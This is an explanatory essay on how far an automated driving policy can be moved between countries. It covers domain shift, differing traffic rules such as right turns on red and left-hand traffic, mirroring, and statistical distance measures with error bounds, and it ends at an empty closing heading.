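# How far a driving policy can be moved: measuring the distance between the country where it was developed and the country where it is deployed

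## What a driving policy learns, and what changes when it crosses a border

A driving policy is the part of an automated driving system that turns sensor readings and a route into a planned path or control commands. Developers usually train and test a policy on driving from one or a few countries, then offer it in others, where the roads look different, people drive differently and the laws are different. A policy with a good safety record in the source country, where the developer built it, may not be as safe in the target country, where the developer wants to deploy it. To find out before deployment, the developer needs a way to measure how far apart the two countries are for that policy.

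A driving policy's inputs vary from system to system. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists camera images, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar, the vehicle's own motion, detailed maps, route commands and, in some recent systems, instructions in ordinary language. The output may be steering and throttle commands, or a path for the next few seconds that a separate controller follows. Some companies use the term "driving policy" more narrowly. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, uses it only for the decision about what to do next, once the perception software has worked out what surrounds the car. The wider sense suits systems that don't clearly separate perception and decision-making.

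Many policies learn by imitation. For each recorded moment i, the developer has the sensor readings oᵢ, the route command cᵢ and the path τᵢ that a human driver then took. In the simplest version, training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to minimise the average of ‖π(oᵢ, cᵢ) − τᵢ‖², where π(o, c) is the path that the network plans. Traffic rules enter this expression only through the paths τᵢ, because the recorded drivers mostly obeyed the law of their own country. If those drivers kept to the right, the network learns to do so by copying their paths, which is also how it learns to stay off the kerb.

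Researchers began to give networks a route command as a separate input because, as Guan and colleagues recount, the same camera image can require a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on where the passenger wants to go. A border creates a similar ambiguity. The same view of a junction can require one action in Germany and another in Britain, and training a network only in Germany does not teach it the difference.

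### Where the traffic rules reside

The older way to build an automated driving system is modular. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which perception software detects objects and drivable areas, prediction software forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds, planning software chooses a path, and control software follows it. Detailed maps often supply the shape and meaning of the lanes, so the system has less to work out from its sensors.

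In such a system an engineer can locate many of the national rules. ROS, an open-source collection of robot software, includes a package that interprets a road map according to the country and the type of road user. ROS's *Lanelet2 Traffic Rules* explains that the package works out right of way, speed limits and which stretches of lane a road user may legally enter, and that programmers can add a set of rules for each country. The short file of German rules, ROS's *GermanTrafficRules.cpp*, translates the code for German sign 274-30 into 30 km/h and the code for the sign at the entrance to a town into 50 km/h, and it sets default limits for roads without signs. The program reports an error if the map contains a sign code that is not listed in the file and that it cannot read directly as a speed, so a developer who used the file unchanged in Britain would soon find out that something was missing.

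Some local knowledge in a modular system is harder to find. When developers train the prediction software on traffic recorded in one place, it reflects how people there merge, yield and take risks. ERCIM News' *Cultural Contexts in AI Design* points out that social norms, compliance with the law and attitudes to risk shape the traffic that developers record, and that this bias passes into driving models in general.

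An end-to-end system replaces the chain of modules with a learned policy whose parts the developer trains together to produce the final driving behaviour. Tesla moved to this design with version 12 of its driving software. According to InsideEVs, chief executive Elon Musk said during a demonstration drive that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code, some of it written explicitly for roundabouts, and that version 12 had "basically none of that". On the same drive, the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the painted stop marker without halting completely. Ashok Elluswamy, a senior Tesla engineer, remarked that only 0.5 percent of human drivers actually stop at stop signs. A policy trained by imitation learns what drivers do, which is not always what the law requires, and both vary from country to country. *Article 39*, Tesla's own account of its supervised system, describes the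 handling of traffic rules and signals as an emergent result of learning from good human driving. If that is right, the national rules are encoded in the policy's weights, where no one can read them directly.

Many current systems fall between the two designs. Guan and colleagues observe that "end-to-end" now covers networks that keep much internal structure, such as explicit objects and lanes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is an example. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that can be trained end to end but also represents objects and the road layout explicitly. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that detailed maps are one more input, and that a separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. A move abroad could therefore require changes to the weights, the maps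 and the checking layer.

The choice of design affects how a developer can adapt a policy to a new country. If the policy uses written rules, engineers can list what the target country requires and change only the rules that differ, whereas a network normally has to be trained further, which alters its weights. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) points out that such retraining makes earlier proofs and validations of the model obsolete. But rule-based planning often adapts poorly to the variety of real roads, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026). The British company Wayve, which trains a single network for the whole driving task, argues that its network adapts more easily to new cities, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports. Wayve has a commercial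 interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible for scenery and road layout. It is less obviously right for traffic rules, because a network may have to unlearn a habit that was correct in every example it trained on.

### The data, the declaration and the road

The development input space is the range of situations in the data the developer used to train, tune and test the policy. For a learned policy, this data partly replaces the written specification used elsewhere in engineering. Ullrich and colleagues note that the assumptions behind such a system are embedded in its architecture and training data, while the test data reflects assumptions about where it may operate. A German developer doesn't need to write down that traffic on a roundabout comes from the left, because the recordings contain no other case.

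The deployment domain consists of the situations that the policy will meet in the target country, how often they occur, and the rules that apply to them. The *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, uses a similar concept, the "target operating domain". It proposes that this domain should identify the actual routes or areas of deployment, because a general description does not specify where in the world they are.

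Both differ from the operational design domain (ODD), which the developer declares. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard that supplies much of the industry's vocabulary, defines the ODD as the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including limits on weather, geography, time of day and type of road. Some of the standard's examples are tied to a place, such as a vehicle that operates only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Others could apply in more than one country, such as a system for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways in fair weather and with good lane markings.

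Suppose a developer in Munich declares an ODD of "urban roads, daylight, up to 50 km/h" and then wants to sell the car in Birmingham. The declaration needs no change, because Birmingham has urban roads and daylight, and the usual limit in English towns, 30 miles per hour, is about 48 km/h. But traffic keeps to the left, so roundabouts run clockwise and the car must yield to vehicles from its right. Painted mini-roundabouts, rare in Munich, are common. At a junction without signs or markings, German law gives priority to the vehicle coming from the right, while British law has no such general rule. A white disc with a red rim and the number 30 means 30 km/h in Munich and 30 miles per hour in Birmingham. Some of these differences change what the cameras record, and others change the correct response to the same image.

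The same problem can arise under European law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a system to recognise ODD conditions such as rain, light, fog, lane markings and road category. Geographical area is on the list only "if applicable". A separate clause requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country of operation. An earlier draft (European Commission, 2021) linked area to traffic rules. Its application form had a line under the ODD heading for the member states and areas where the system "had been assessed to comply with local traffic rules". The form in the 2022 regulation has no such line.

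A longer declaration would help only up to a point. Ryan and McDermid (2024), safety researchers at the University of York, note that even a detailed formal description of an operating domain rests on human understanding of what varies. People list the differences that matter to them, but a network may also have come to depend on something nobody thought to list, such as the colour of the asphalt or the usual height of kerbs.

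The mismatch can also grow as the car drives. Guan and colleagues explain that when a policy trained by imitation departs slightly from what a human driver would have done, it can reach positions that are rare in the training data, where it is more likely to make another error. In an unfamiliar country the first small error may come sooner, and the car is then in an unfamiliar position as well as on unfamiliar roads.

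### Supervised assistance and self-driving

Evidence about policies abroad comes from both driver support and automated driving products. SAE International divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 0 to 2 are driver support, in which the person in the driver's seat must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as needed (SAE International, 2021). Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, in which the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system alerts them. At Levels 4 and 5, the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. The level describes how driver and system share the work, not how good the policy is, so a Level 2 product can have a very capable policy.

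Effective supervision makes it harder to judge a policy by its crash record. The supervising driver's job, as J3016 defines it, includes responding to inappropriate actions by the system, so many of the policy's mistakes never become crashes. Suppose a policy makes one potentially fatal error every 10,000 km and drivers catch 99 in every 100, which leaves one crash per million km. In a new country the policy makes such errors twice as often, but drivers there are warier and catch 199 in every 200. The crash rate is still one per million km, so the crash record doesn't show that the policy has become twice as dangerous.

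Counts of driver interventions recover some of this information, but they also depend on how nervous the driver is. A nervous driver may take over early when the policy would not have made an error. Waymo argues that only driving without a human in the car exposes "novel situations that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". Waymo has an interest in this argument because it competes with companies that sell supervised systems, but that does not make the argument wrong. A low crash rate under supervision reflects the driver and the policy together, so it is little evidence of what would happen if the driver were asleep.

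### Why a driving licence travels

Under the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic and the 1968 Vienna Convention, participating countries let visiting human drivers use their home licences, sometimes together with an International Driving Permit, which is essentially a translation. Visitors do not take a new test, even when moving from right-hand to left-hand traffic. New residents often face stricter rules and may have to exchange their licence or pass a local test.

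This practice assumes that people have abilities and experience that no driving examiner checks. An adult told to "keep left here" can apply the instruction at once to lanes, roundabouts and overtaking, without having practised any of them. A visitor who does not recognise a sign can often guess its meaning, and one who is unsure tends to slow down and watch the other cars. A short test is enough because the examiner can assume many years' experience of how children, dogs and impatient people behave. These assumptions sometimes fail, as when a visitor pulls out onto the wrong side of an empty road, but countries accept that risk.

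None of this is safe to assume of a driving policy. A network may have no input through which anyone could tell it to keep left. Some recent systems accept instructions in language, but they need testing to see whether one sentence reliably changes the driving in every situation it should affect. A modular system with a file of national rules is closer to the human visitor in this respect, since an engineer can at least state the new rule. A network also doesn't necessarily slow down in unfamiliar situations. It produces a path for any input unless its designers have added some way of recognising the unfamiliar.

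The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, reaches a similar conclusion from the regulator's side in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025). It finds that automated systems make decisions in a fundamentally different way from people, and that neither the rules for human drivers nor the rules for the vehicles they drive fit these systems. Governments are now writing new rules. UN News (2026) reported that global rules agreed in June 2026 require automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and require manufacturers to demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of a draft UN Regulation on the approval of such systems, which will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries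 object within six months.

### A question in three parts

"Generalisation distance" is a convenient name for how far the deployment domain lies from the development input space, defined so that it should predict loss of performance. An example is how far Birmingham is from Munich for a particular policy developed in Munich. The term is not established and has no single agreed formula. Anyone who wants a number has to decide in which space to compare the two places, which measure to use, and how great the distance can be before the policy's safety record no longer counts.

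The space in which distance is measured can change which of two places is further away. One could compare camera images, the features that a network computes from them, lists of road conditions, or the policy's own errors in each place. Judged by images, Munich in July may be closer to Birmingham than to Munich under snow. Birmingham is further away if the comparison uses traffic rules, because Munich's rules stay the same when it snows.

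The measure is also unsettled. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) uses a related term, "transfer distance", and measures it with the Hellinger distance in one experiment and the Kullback–Leibler divergence in another. Both compare two probability distributions, but the first never exceeds 1 and the second has no upper limit, so a value of 0.8 means something different in each. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of camera-based driving policies, instead counts how many environmental factors have changed. This count is easy to understand, but it gives a change in the weather the same weight as a change in the side of the road that traffic drives on.

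The limit on transfer distance is the hardest part to justify. Transfer distance helps determine an upper bound on a system's error in a new environment, but the actual error may be lower. The tolerable distance also depends on the use. A developer might accept a larger distance with an attentive driver at the wheel than in a driverless taxi, and would have to defend the choice in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. A distance of 0.3 is of little use until tests have shown how much worse the policy drives at 0.3 than at 0.1.

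## Why a change of rules is unlike a change of scenery

Let x be what a driving policy receives at one moment, such as camera images, its own speed and a route command, and let y be the right action. We can then describe driving in a country with P(x), how often each input occurs there, and P(y | x), how likely each action is to be right given the input. A domain shift is any difference between the source and target countries that can change how well the policy performs. It matters whether P(x) or P(y | x) has changed, because a method that measures changes in P(x) may miss a change in P(y | x) entirely.

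In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must then do so in cartoons. The pictures look different, but the correct label for each animal is the same. A policy developed in dry Madrid faces a covariate shift in rainy Bergen, where wet roads are far more common but the right speed for a given wet bend is the same.

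In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input calls for a different action. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes this as the hardest kind of shift for any model that learns from examples, because no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. Someone has to give the model information about the change, such as new labelled examples. Practice in light rain probably helps a policy in heavy rain, since the two look alike and call for similar driving. But practice at red lights in one country cannot show whether another country allows a right turn on red.

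A support gap exists when the target country contains inputs for which P(x) is zero in the source country. An Australian road train, a lorry pulling several trailers, does not occur in recordings from Munich. If an input is rare in the source country, the developer can give each recorded example the weight P_target(x) / P_source(x), so that a scene ten times as common in the target country counts ten times as much in training. This method cannot be used for the road train, because the denominator is zero and the recordings contain no examples to weight.

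*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that a support gap also undermines the usual definition of concept shift. Where P(x) is zero in the source country, the source data does not determine P(y | x), so an average difference between the two countries' rules can take an arbitrary value if it includes such inputs. For example, if no Munich driver has met a road train, nobody can tell from data whether Munich drivers treat road trains differently from Queensland drivers.

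These definitions come from tasks such as sorting pictures, where an answer has no effect on the next picture. But a car's action affects what happens next, and other road users may respond differently to the same manoeuvre in another country. If xₜ is the current input and aₜ the car's action, this difference changes P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ). For example, when a driver edges into dense traffic, others may make room in one city and close the gap in another. Recordings of human driving are an incomplete guide to these responses because they only show how people reacted to the human driver's manoeuvres, which may differ from those the policy would have chosen.

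The vehicle may change too. In left-hand traffic the steering wheel is usually on the right, as AARoads Wiki's *Left- and right-hand traffic* notes. A manufacturer that sells a different model abroad may also mount the cameras at another height or angle, in which case the same street produces a different input x. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, treat the country border as the logical boundary between environments, and the sensor set-up as the decisive difference between vehicles.

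Ullrich and colleagues also argue that in practice recognising a shift matters more than determining its kind, because the process that generates the data is often unknown. This is sensible advice for monitoring a system already on the road. A developer deciding what to measure before deployment also needs to know the kind of shift, because unlabelled footage from the target country can reveal a support gap but may show no sign of a different rule.

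### Sorting the differences between countries

Some support gaps follow from international law. The *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968) lets countries choose between a triangle and a diamond for warning signs. For stop signs, they can choose between a red octagon and a circle with a red border that contains a triangle, and the word "stop" on either may be in English or the national language. Each country must use one design of each sign throughout its territory. A policy developed in a single country is therefore unlikely to have encountered the designs that country did not choose, although the right response to both stop signs is the same.

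Speed-limit signs have the opposite problem. A 30 means kilometres per hour in Munich and miles per hour in Birmingham, which is a concept shift. The treaty lets each country choose the unit and makes the letters for kilometres or miles optional. Town-name signs at the edge of a town cause the same kind of shift and show even less information, because they can bring into force whatever rules the country has for built-up areas without stating them.

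Germany, unlike Britain, has a rule of priority to the right, under which drivers give way to vehicles coming from their right. The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* requires countries with right-hand traffic to apply this rule at most junctions without signs or signals. Human drivers also struggle with it, because nothing at the junction marks it. The U.S. Army's *Stay safe driving*, a guide for Americans stationed in Germany, quotes a specialist at the local driver-testing station who calls ignorance of the rule "the biggest weakness that we see".

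Trams, animals and snow can be covariate shifts or support gaps, depending on what the development data contains. The Convention on Road Traffic requires other drivers to give way to vehicles on rails. A policy developed in Munich, which has trams, only has to handle more or fewer of them elsewhere, while the data for a policy from a city without trams includes neither the vehicle nor the rule. The same treaty recommends that herders divide large flocks into sections with gaps for traffic, a scene that few urban recordings include. Snow appears in development data from Munich but not from Singapore. It can also change the vehicle. European Consumer Centre Germany's *Driving in Germany* explains that winter or all-season tyres are compulsory there in winter conditions, and a car on summer tyres needs a longer distance to stop.

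Bicycle streets combine several kinds of shift. On a German bicycle street, other vehicles may enter only if an additional sign admits them, and they may not exceed 30 km/h. The sign is a support gap for a policy from a country without such streets. *StVO Novelle 2021* (2021), from the road-safety campaign Gib Acht im Verkehr, lists further changes to the German road code, including bicycle zones and a clarification that cyclists may ride side by side unless they obstruct others. A policy will therefore probably encounter more pairs of cyclists. Another new rule limits vehicles over 3.5 tonnes to walking pace when they turn right in towns. A van and a lorry may therefore need different speeds at the same corner even when they record the same image, so a policy that drives both needs the vehicle's weight as an input.

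Sometimes the classification depends on how the policy processes camera images. *Particularities of Driving in Québec*, from the province's automobile insurance agency (SAAQ), warns visitors that traffic lights in North America are on the far side of the junction, not at the stop line. For a policy that plans from the whole image, the layout is unfamiliar but the stop line still marks where to stop, so the shift is in P(x). But if perception software reduces the image to "red light, 25 metres ahead", the same input requires the policy to stop after almost 25 metres in Europe and much sooner in Québec, before the junction, which is a concept shift.

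Informal customs are the hardest to list because they appear in no statute. In Pittsburgh, a driver waiting to turn left often goes first when the light turns green, and oncoming drivers allow it. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a model that receives the region as an input, suggests that a policy from elsewhere would repeatedly accelerate at the green light and then have to brake. Such a policy need not make the "Pittsburgh left" itself, but it must expect other drivers to. Ullrich and colleagues also list how far pedestrians assert priority, how much people tolerate traffic violations, and when drivers honk.

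### The same red light in two cities

New York state law lets drivers turn right at a steady red light after stopping, provided that they yield to pedestrians and other traffic and no sign forbids the turn (New York State Senate, *Traffic-control signal indications*). The permission applies "except in a city having a population of one million or more", and New York City is the only such city in the state. At a red light with no sign about turning, a driver may therefore turn right in Yonkers but must wait in neighboring New York City. Signs allow the turn on more than 300 New York City streets, according to Bay News 9's *More than 300 New York City streets allow right on red* (2019).

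Suppose that a policy drives without error in Yonkers, turning on red whenever it may, and that the two cities yield exactly the same images with the same frequencies. In 3% of frames the car has stopped at a red light in the right-hand lane, the way is clear and there is no sign. Let f_Y(x) be the right action in Yonkers and f_N(x) the right action in New York City. The policy has learned f_Y, so in New York City

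error = P( f_Y(x) ≠ f_N(x) ) = 0.03.

The distance between the two sets of images is zero, whichever formula the developer chooses, because the sets are identical. Chen and Xia restate an earlier theorem that limits the damage in a simple setting with two possible answers:

target error ≤ source error + input distance + rule difference.

The rule difference is the average disagreement between f_Y and f_N. Here the right-hand side is 0 + 0 + 0.03 = 0.03, which equals the policy's actual error. A developer who measured only the input distance would have expected no error.

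This case appears in three percent of frames, or 1,080 of the 36,000 frames in an hour of driving at ten frames per second. If a typical wait lasts 30 seconds, or 300 frames, the policy would run between three and four red lights an hour.

A measure that compares only images, however good, cannot detect concept shift itself, because it gives the same value for the same images whether or not the law differs between the two countries.

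Real recordings may still contain traces of the rule. At a red light, the cars ahead tend to wait in New York City, while some of them turn in Yonkers, so video from the two cities would differ slightly. But a measure that detected this difference would register it as a change in traffic, which might equally come from more pedestrians on the crossings. To learn the rule, the developer needs the target country's written law or recordings that pair each scene with what a local driver did.

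The sign that announces a rule may also be out of view by the time the car needs to follow the rule. The Government of Québec permits right turns on red except on the island of Montréal and where a sign forbids them. According to SAAQ's *What's New on Québec Roads?*, the signs announcing the island's ban are at its bridges, tunnels, ferries and airport. A policy that uses only the last few seconds of video would no longer have this information when it reached a traffic light downtown, and a car that operates only on the island might never pass one of the signs.

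The size of a rule difference doesn't determine how dangerous it is. A policy developed in New York City and moved to Yonkers would disagree with the Yonkers policy in the same 3% of frames, but only by waiting when it could have turned. It would lose time and perhaps attract honking, but it wouldn't break the law, because the turn is optional. In Germany, according to the petitions committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, a driver may turn right on red only where a sign with a green arrow on a black background hangs beside the light. A Yonkers policy deployed there would run red lights at intersections without that sign, whereas a German policy deployed in Yonkers would just be overcautious.

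### Adding the country to the input

An obvious remedy is to give the policy the name of the city or country along with the image. Zhu and colleagues describe training without this information as an ill-posed problem with ambiguous examples, since the same scene appears in the data with different answers. If the input includes the city, one function can return "turn" for (red light, Yonkers) and "wait" for (red light, New York City) without contradiction.

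Yet the label gives the policy from Yonkers no new information. Every example in its data is labeled "Yonkers", so any input labeled "New York City" has probability zero in the source, and the concept shift has become a support gap. The network will still plan a path when given the unfamiliar label, but nothing in its training determines whether that path is legal.

Adding the label to the input also changes the measured distance, although nothing on the streets has changed. The total variation distance, a common measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 between the images from the two cities. With the label included, it is 1, the highest possible value, because the event "the label is Yonkers" always occurs in one city and never in the other. The label makes the gap easy to detect, but the distance between Yonkers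 and Mumbai would also be 1, so the measure no longer distinguishes a neighbouring city from one on another continent.

Chen and Xia propose a definition that still works when the inputs do not overlap. It uses optimal transport, the cheapest way of rearranging one distribution into the other, to pair each source input with target inputs that are close to it. The input distance is the average cost of moving between the members of a pair, apart from a smoothing term, and the rule difference is the average distance between their right actions:

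rule difference = average over pairs (x_S, x_T) of d( y given x_S, y given x_T ).

In the New York example, suppose that changing the city label adds λ to the distance between two inputs. The pairing with the smallest total distance matches each Yonkers image with the identical image from New York City. Without the smoothing term, the input distance is then λ, and the rule difference is 0.03 if d is 1 when the actions differ and 0 when they agree. The method recovers the disagreement over red lights, but it requires the correct actions in New York City. The developer also chose the value of λ, which is not a property of either city.

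Giving the policy a description of the local rules may be more useful than giving it a place name. The description could include whether a driver may turn on red, which side of the road traffic keeps to and what unit the speed signs use. A policy trained this way on data from both Yonkers and Munich would have encountered "no turn on red without a permitting sign" in the German data, and might apply it in New York City despite having no data from there. But it would have no examples of that rule on American streets, so the developer could not assume it would work without testing it.

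### Driving in a mirror

Concept shift can make two countries differ more than their images suggest, but they can also differ less. A photograph of a street in a country that drives on the left looks much like a mirrored photograph from a country that drives on the right. Without the mirroring, the two images are far apart when compared pixel by pixel, because the oncoming cars, the kerb and most of the signs are on opposite sides.

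Write M for reflection, which swaps left and right in an image, a path or a route command. If the target country were an exact mirror image of the source country, the developer could reuse the policy π in the form

π′(x) = M π(Mx).

The car's computer would reflect each incoming image and route command, use the original policy, π, to plan a path, and reflect the path back. The resulting policy, π′, would drive abroad exactly as well as π does at home. A distance that allows for reflection would take the smaller of two values, one for the source images as recorded and one for their mirror images, and the mirror-image value would be zero.

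Much of traffic law still applies when left and right are swapped. The Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep near the edge of the carriageway "appropriate to the direction of traffic" and normally to overtake on the opposite side, without naming left or right. Under the Convention on Road Signs and Signals, even the position of the red lamp in a horizontal traffic light depends on which side of the road people drive on.

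But priority at unsigned junctions is not mirrored. Countries with left-hand traffic can set their own rule, so a mirrored German policy would yield needlessly to vehicles from the left in Britain. A mirrored policy from Yonkers would turn left on red in London, which Zhu and colleagues cite as a city that prohibits turns on red. Text on signs becomes unreadable in a mirror. The red bar on a prohibition sign slopes down from left to right in every country that follows the treaty, but it slopes the other way in the reflected image. The car's sensors may not be symmetrical either. If one camera sits to the left of the windscreen's centre, the reflected image corresponds to a camera on the right, which the original policy never had.

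Neural networks can pick up much subtler asymmetries. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell photographs from their mirror images. On pictures of people from Instagram, it was correct 92% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It still reached 80% when the researchers cropped the pictures at random to remove some traces of image processing, and 74% when they also trained it on pictures without text. Shirt collars were one clue, and cameras and image compression also left asymmetric traces that people cannot perceive. A driving policy could likewise come to depend on details that reflection reverses, although these pictures were not street scenes.

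In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tested flipping on images from real roads. They trained PilotNet, a small network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image, on either original or flipped American images, then tested it on recordings of highways in Queensland, Australia. The mean squared error was 344 with the original images and 930 with the flipped ones. After further training on 30,000 selected frames of Australian highway data, the error fell to 4.17 for the network first trained on original images and 3.51 for the one first trained on flipped images. Flipping therefore made the network worse on its own, but somewhat better when local training followed. ResNet, a larger network, showed the same pattern.

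Mehraban and colleagues attribute the failure of flipping alone to mirrored signs, text and other asymmetric features, but unreversed steering angles seem a more likely cause. Their description of the method mentions flipping the images but not reversing the recorded angles. If they left the angles alone, the network learned to steer left on bends to the right. The ResNet results fit this explanation. A line fitted through predicted and actual steering angles sloped slightly upwards for the network trained on original images (0.12) and clearly downwards for the one trained on flipped images (−0.55).

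Even without flipping, a squared error of 344 means the steering angle was typically off by about 18 degrees, on highways that were mostly straight or gently curved. Staying in a lane takes much the same steering on either side of the road, so the change of side probably explains only a small part of this error. The American and Australian recordings also came from different vehicles and cameras, and differences in camera position or steering response could produce errors this large. An experiment to isolate the effect of left-hand traffic would have to use the same car and sensors in both countries and mirror the steering angles along with the images.

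## Statistical distances between two countries' driving data

A developer who has recordings from both countries can compute a distance between them before the policy has driven abroad. The developer describes each recording by a set of numbers, called its features, and then applies a formula that compares the features from the two countries.

### Choosing the features

The simplest features to compare are the brightness values of pixels. The developer can count how often each value occurs in each country's images and compare the two histograms. A histogram doesn't record where in the image a pixel lies, so a street and its mirror image have the same histogram. The distance between two countries could therefore be zero even if one drives on the right and the other on the left.

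Trajectories, the paths and speeds of road users over time, suit software that predicts what other road users will do. But they leave out weather, signs and road surfaces, so two countries can have similar trajectories and still produce quite different camera images.

The developer can also compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image or a traffic scene before producing its output. An embedding from the policy itself tends to leave out details that don't affect its driving, such as the colour of the buses, but it may also leave out some that should. If the network never learned to tell a German bicycle-street sign from other blue signs, their embeddings may be nearly identical, in which case the distance will not reflect the difference between the signs.

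### Four measures

Suppose the feature is speed. Let F_S(v) be the share of vehicles in the source recordings that drive at speed v or slower, and F_T(v) the same share in the target recordings. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two:

KS = max over v of | F_S(v) − F_T(v) |.

The Wasserstein distance adds up the gap over all speeds:

W = ∫ | F_S(v) − F_T(v) | dv.

W is the smallest average change in speed that would turn one distribution into the other, so it is measured here in metres per second.

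If every vehicle drives at 10 m/s in the source country and 11 m/s in the target country, KS is 1, its highest possible value, and W is 1 m/s. If the target vehicles drive at 30 m/s instead, KS is still 1 but W is 20 m/s. Rare events have little effect on either measure. Suppose all vehicles on the source country's motorways drive at 30 m/s, while in the target country 99% drive at that speed and 1% drive at 60 m/s (216 km/h). KS is then only 0.01 and W is 0.3 m/s, although a car approaching from behind at twice the usual speed is a serious danger to a policy that is changing lanes.

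The two sets of recordings also need a similar mix of roads. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, computed Wasserstein distances between vehicle speeds in four road layouts. The distance was 3.25 m/s between urban merges and highway merges, and 1.36 m/s between intersections and roundabouts. If a developer compared highway merges in one country with urban merges in another, a distance of 3 m/s might be due entirely to the difference in road layout.

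In this simple form, both formulas handle one feature at a time. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of features. It uses a similarity score k(a, b), often exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), which is 1 for identical scenes and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k within the source + average k within the target − 2 × average k between source and target.

If the two distributions are the same, a source scene is on average as similar to a target scene as to another source scene, and the MMD is zero. The developer must choose γ, which sets how quickly similarity falls as scenes become less alike. If γ is so large that no two scenes count as similar, or so small that they all do, the MMD is close to zero however different the countries are.

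For the classifier-based distance, the developer mixes equal numbers of frames from both countries and trains a network to tell which country each frame comes from. If e is the share of new frames that the network assigns to the wrong country, then

proxy distance = 2(1 − 2e).

A network that can only guess has an error of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0, and one that makes no mistakes gives the maximum distance, 2. The formula comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which shows that one kind of divergence between two samples equals 2 × (1 − the sum of the best classifier's error rates on the two samples). When the samples are equally large, this sum is twice the overall error rate e, so the divergence is 2(1 − 2e).

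### From distance to error

Ben-David and colleagues also prove that a distance can limit the error in the target country. Their first theorem has the same form as the inequality that Chen and Xia restate, but its input distance covers every event whose frequency differs between the two countries, which makes it needlessly large, and nobody can estimate it accurately from a limited sample. Their second theorem counts only differences that could matter to the kind of model in use. It covers models that choose between two answers, such as "brake" and "don't brake". Without a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it is

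ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_T(h) is the target error, the share of inputs in the target country for which policy h chooses the wrong answer. The developer wants to limit this error but can't measure it yet. Ordinary testing in the home country gives the source error, ε_S(h).

The divergence d(S, T) depends on the family of models the policy belongs to, such as all networks with the same architecture. Two models in the family may disagree more often in one country than in the other. The divergence is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate across all pairs of models in the family.

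The last term, λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), is the sum of the errors in the two countries for the best joint model h*, the single model in the family that makes this sum smallest.

The inequality holds because, in the target country, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher in the target country than in the source country. In the source country, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these bounds gives the right-hand side.

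In the example of Yonkers and New York City, the images are identical and the Yonkers policy makes no errors in Yonkers, so the first two terms are zero. The correct action differs between the cities in 3% of frames. Any single model must be wrong about each of those frames in one city or the other, so its two errors add up to at least 0.03, and λ is 0.03. Concept shift therefore appears in the bound only as part of λ.

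The developer can't estimate λ from unlabelled footage, because the error of h* in the target country depends on the right actions there. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source model. They ignore λ in their own experiments, which classify product reviews as positive or negative, because a single model can probably do this well for every type of product. A developer can't assume that a single driving policy will do well under two countries' traffic laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes two target problems that are consistent with the same source data but require different answers. No method that learns only from the source data can guarantee a low error on both.

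Adding the name of the city to the input doesn't solve the problem. One model could then be right in both cities, so λ would fall to zero. But the divergence would rise to 2, because two models could agree on every Yonkers frame and disagree on every New York City frame. The bound would then allow any error.

Engineers sometimes try to shrink the divergence by training a network to produce features that look the same in both countries. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that a smaller divergence may not be enough if no single model does well in both places. Where traffic rules differ, this kind of training could even be harmful, because it removes the features a policy would use to identify which country's rules apply.

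*From Approximation to Emergence* also mentions a recent approach in which the learning algorithm examines unlabelled target data and may reject it instead of producing a model. This would be a sensible precaution in a country that looks different, but an algorithm with training data from Yonkers would have no basis for rejecting unlabelled images from New York City.

### London and San Francisco

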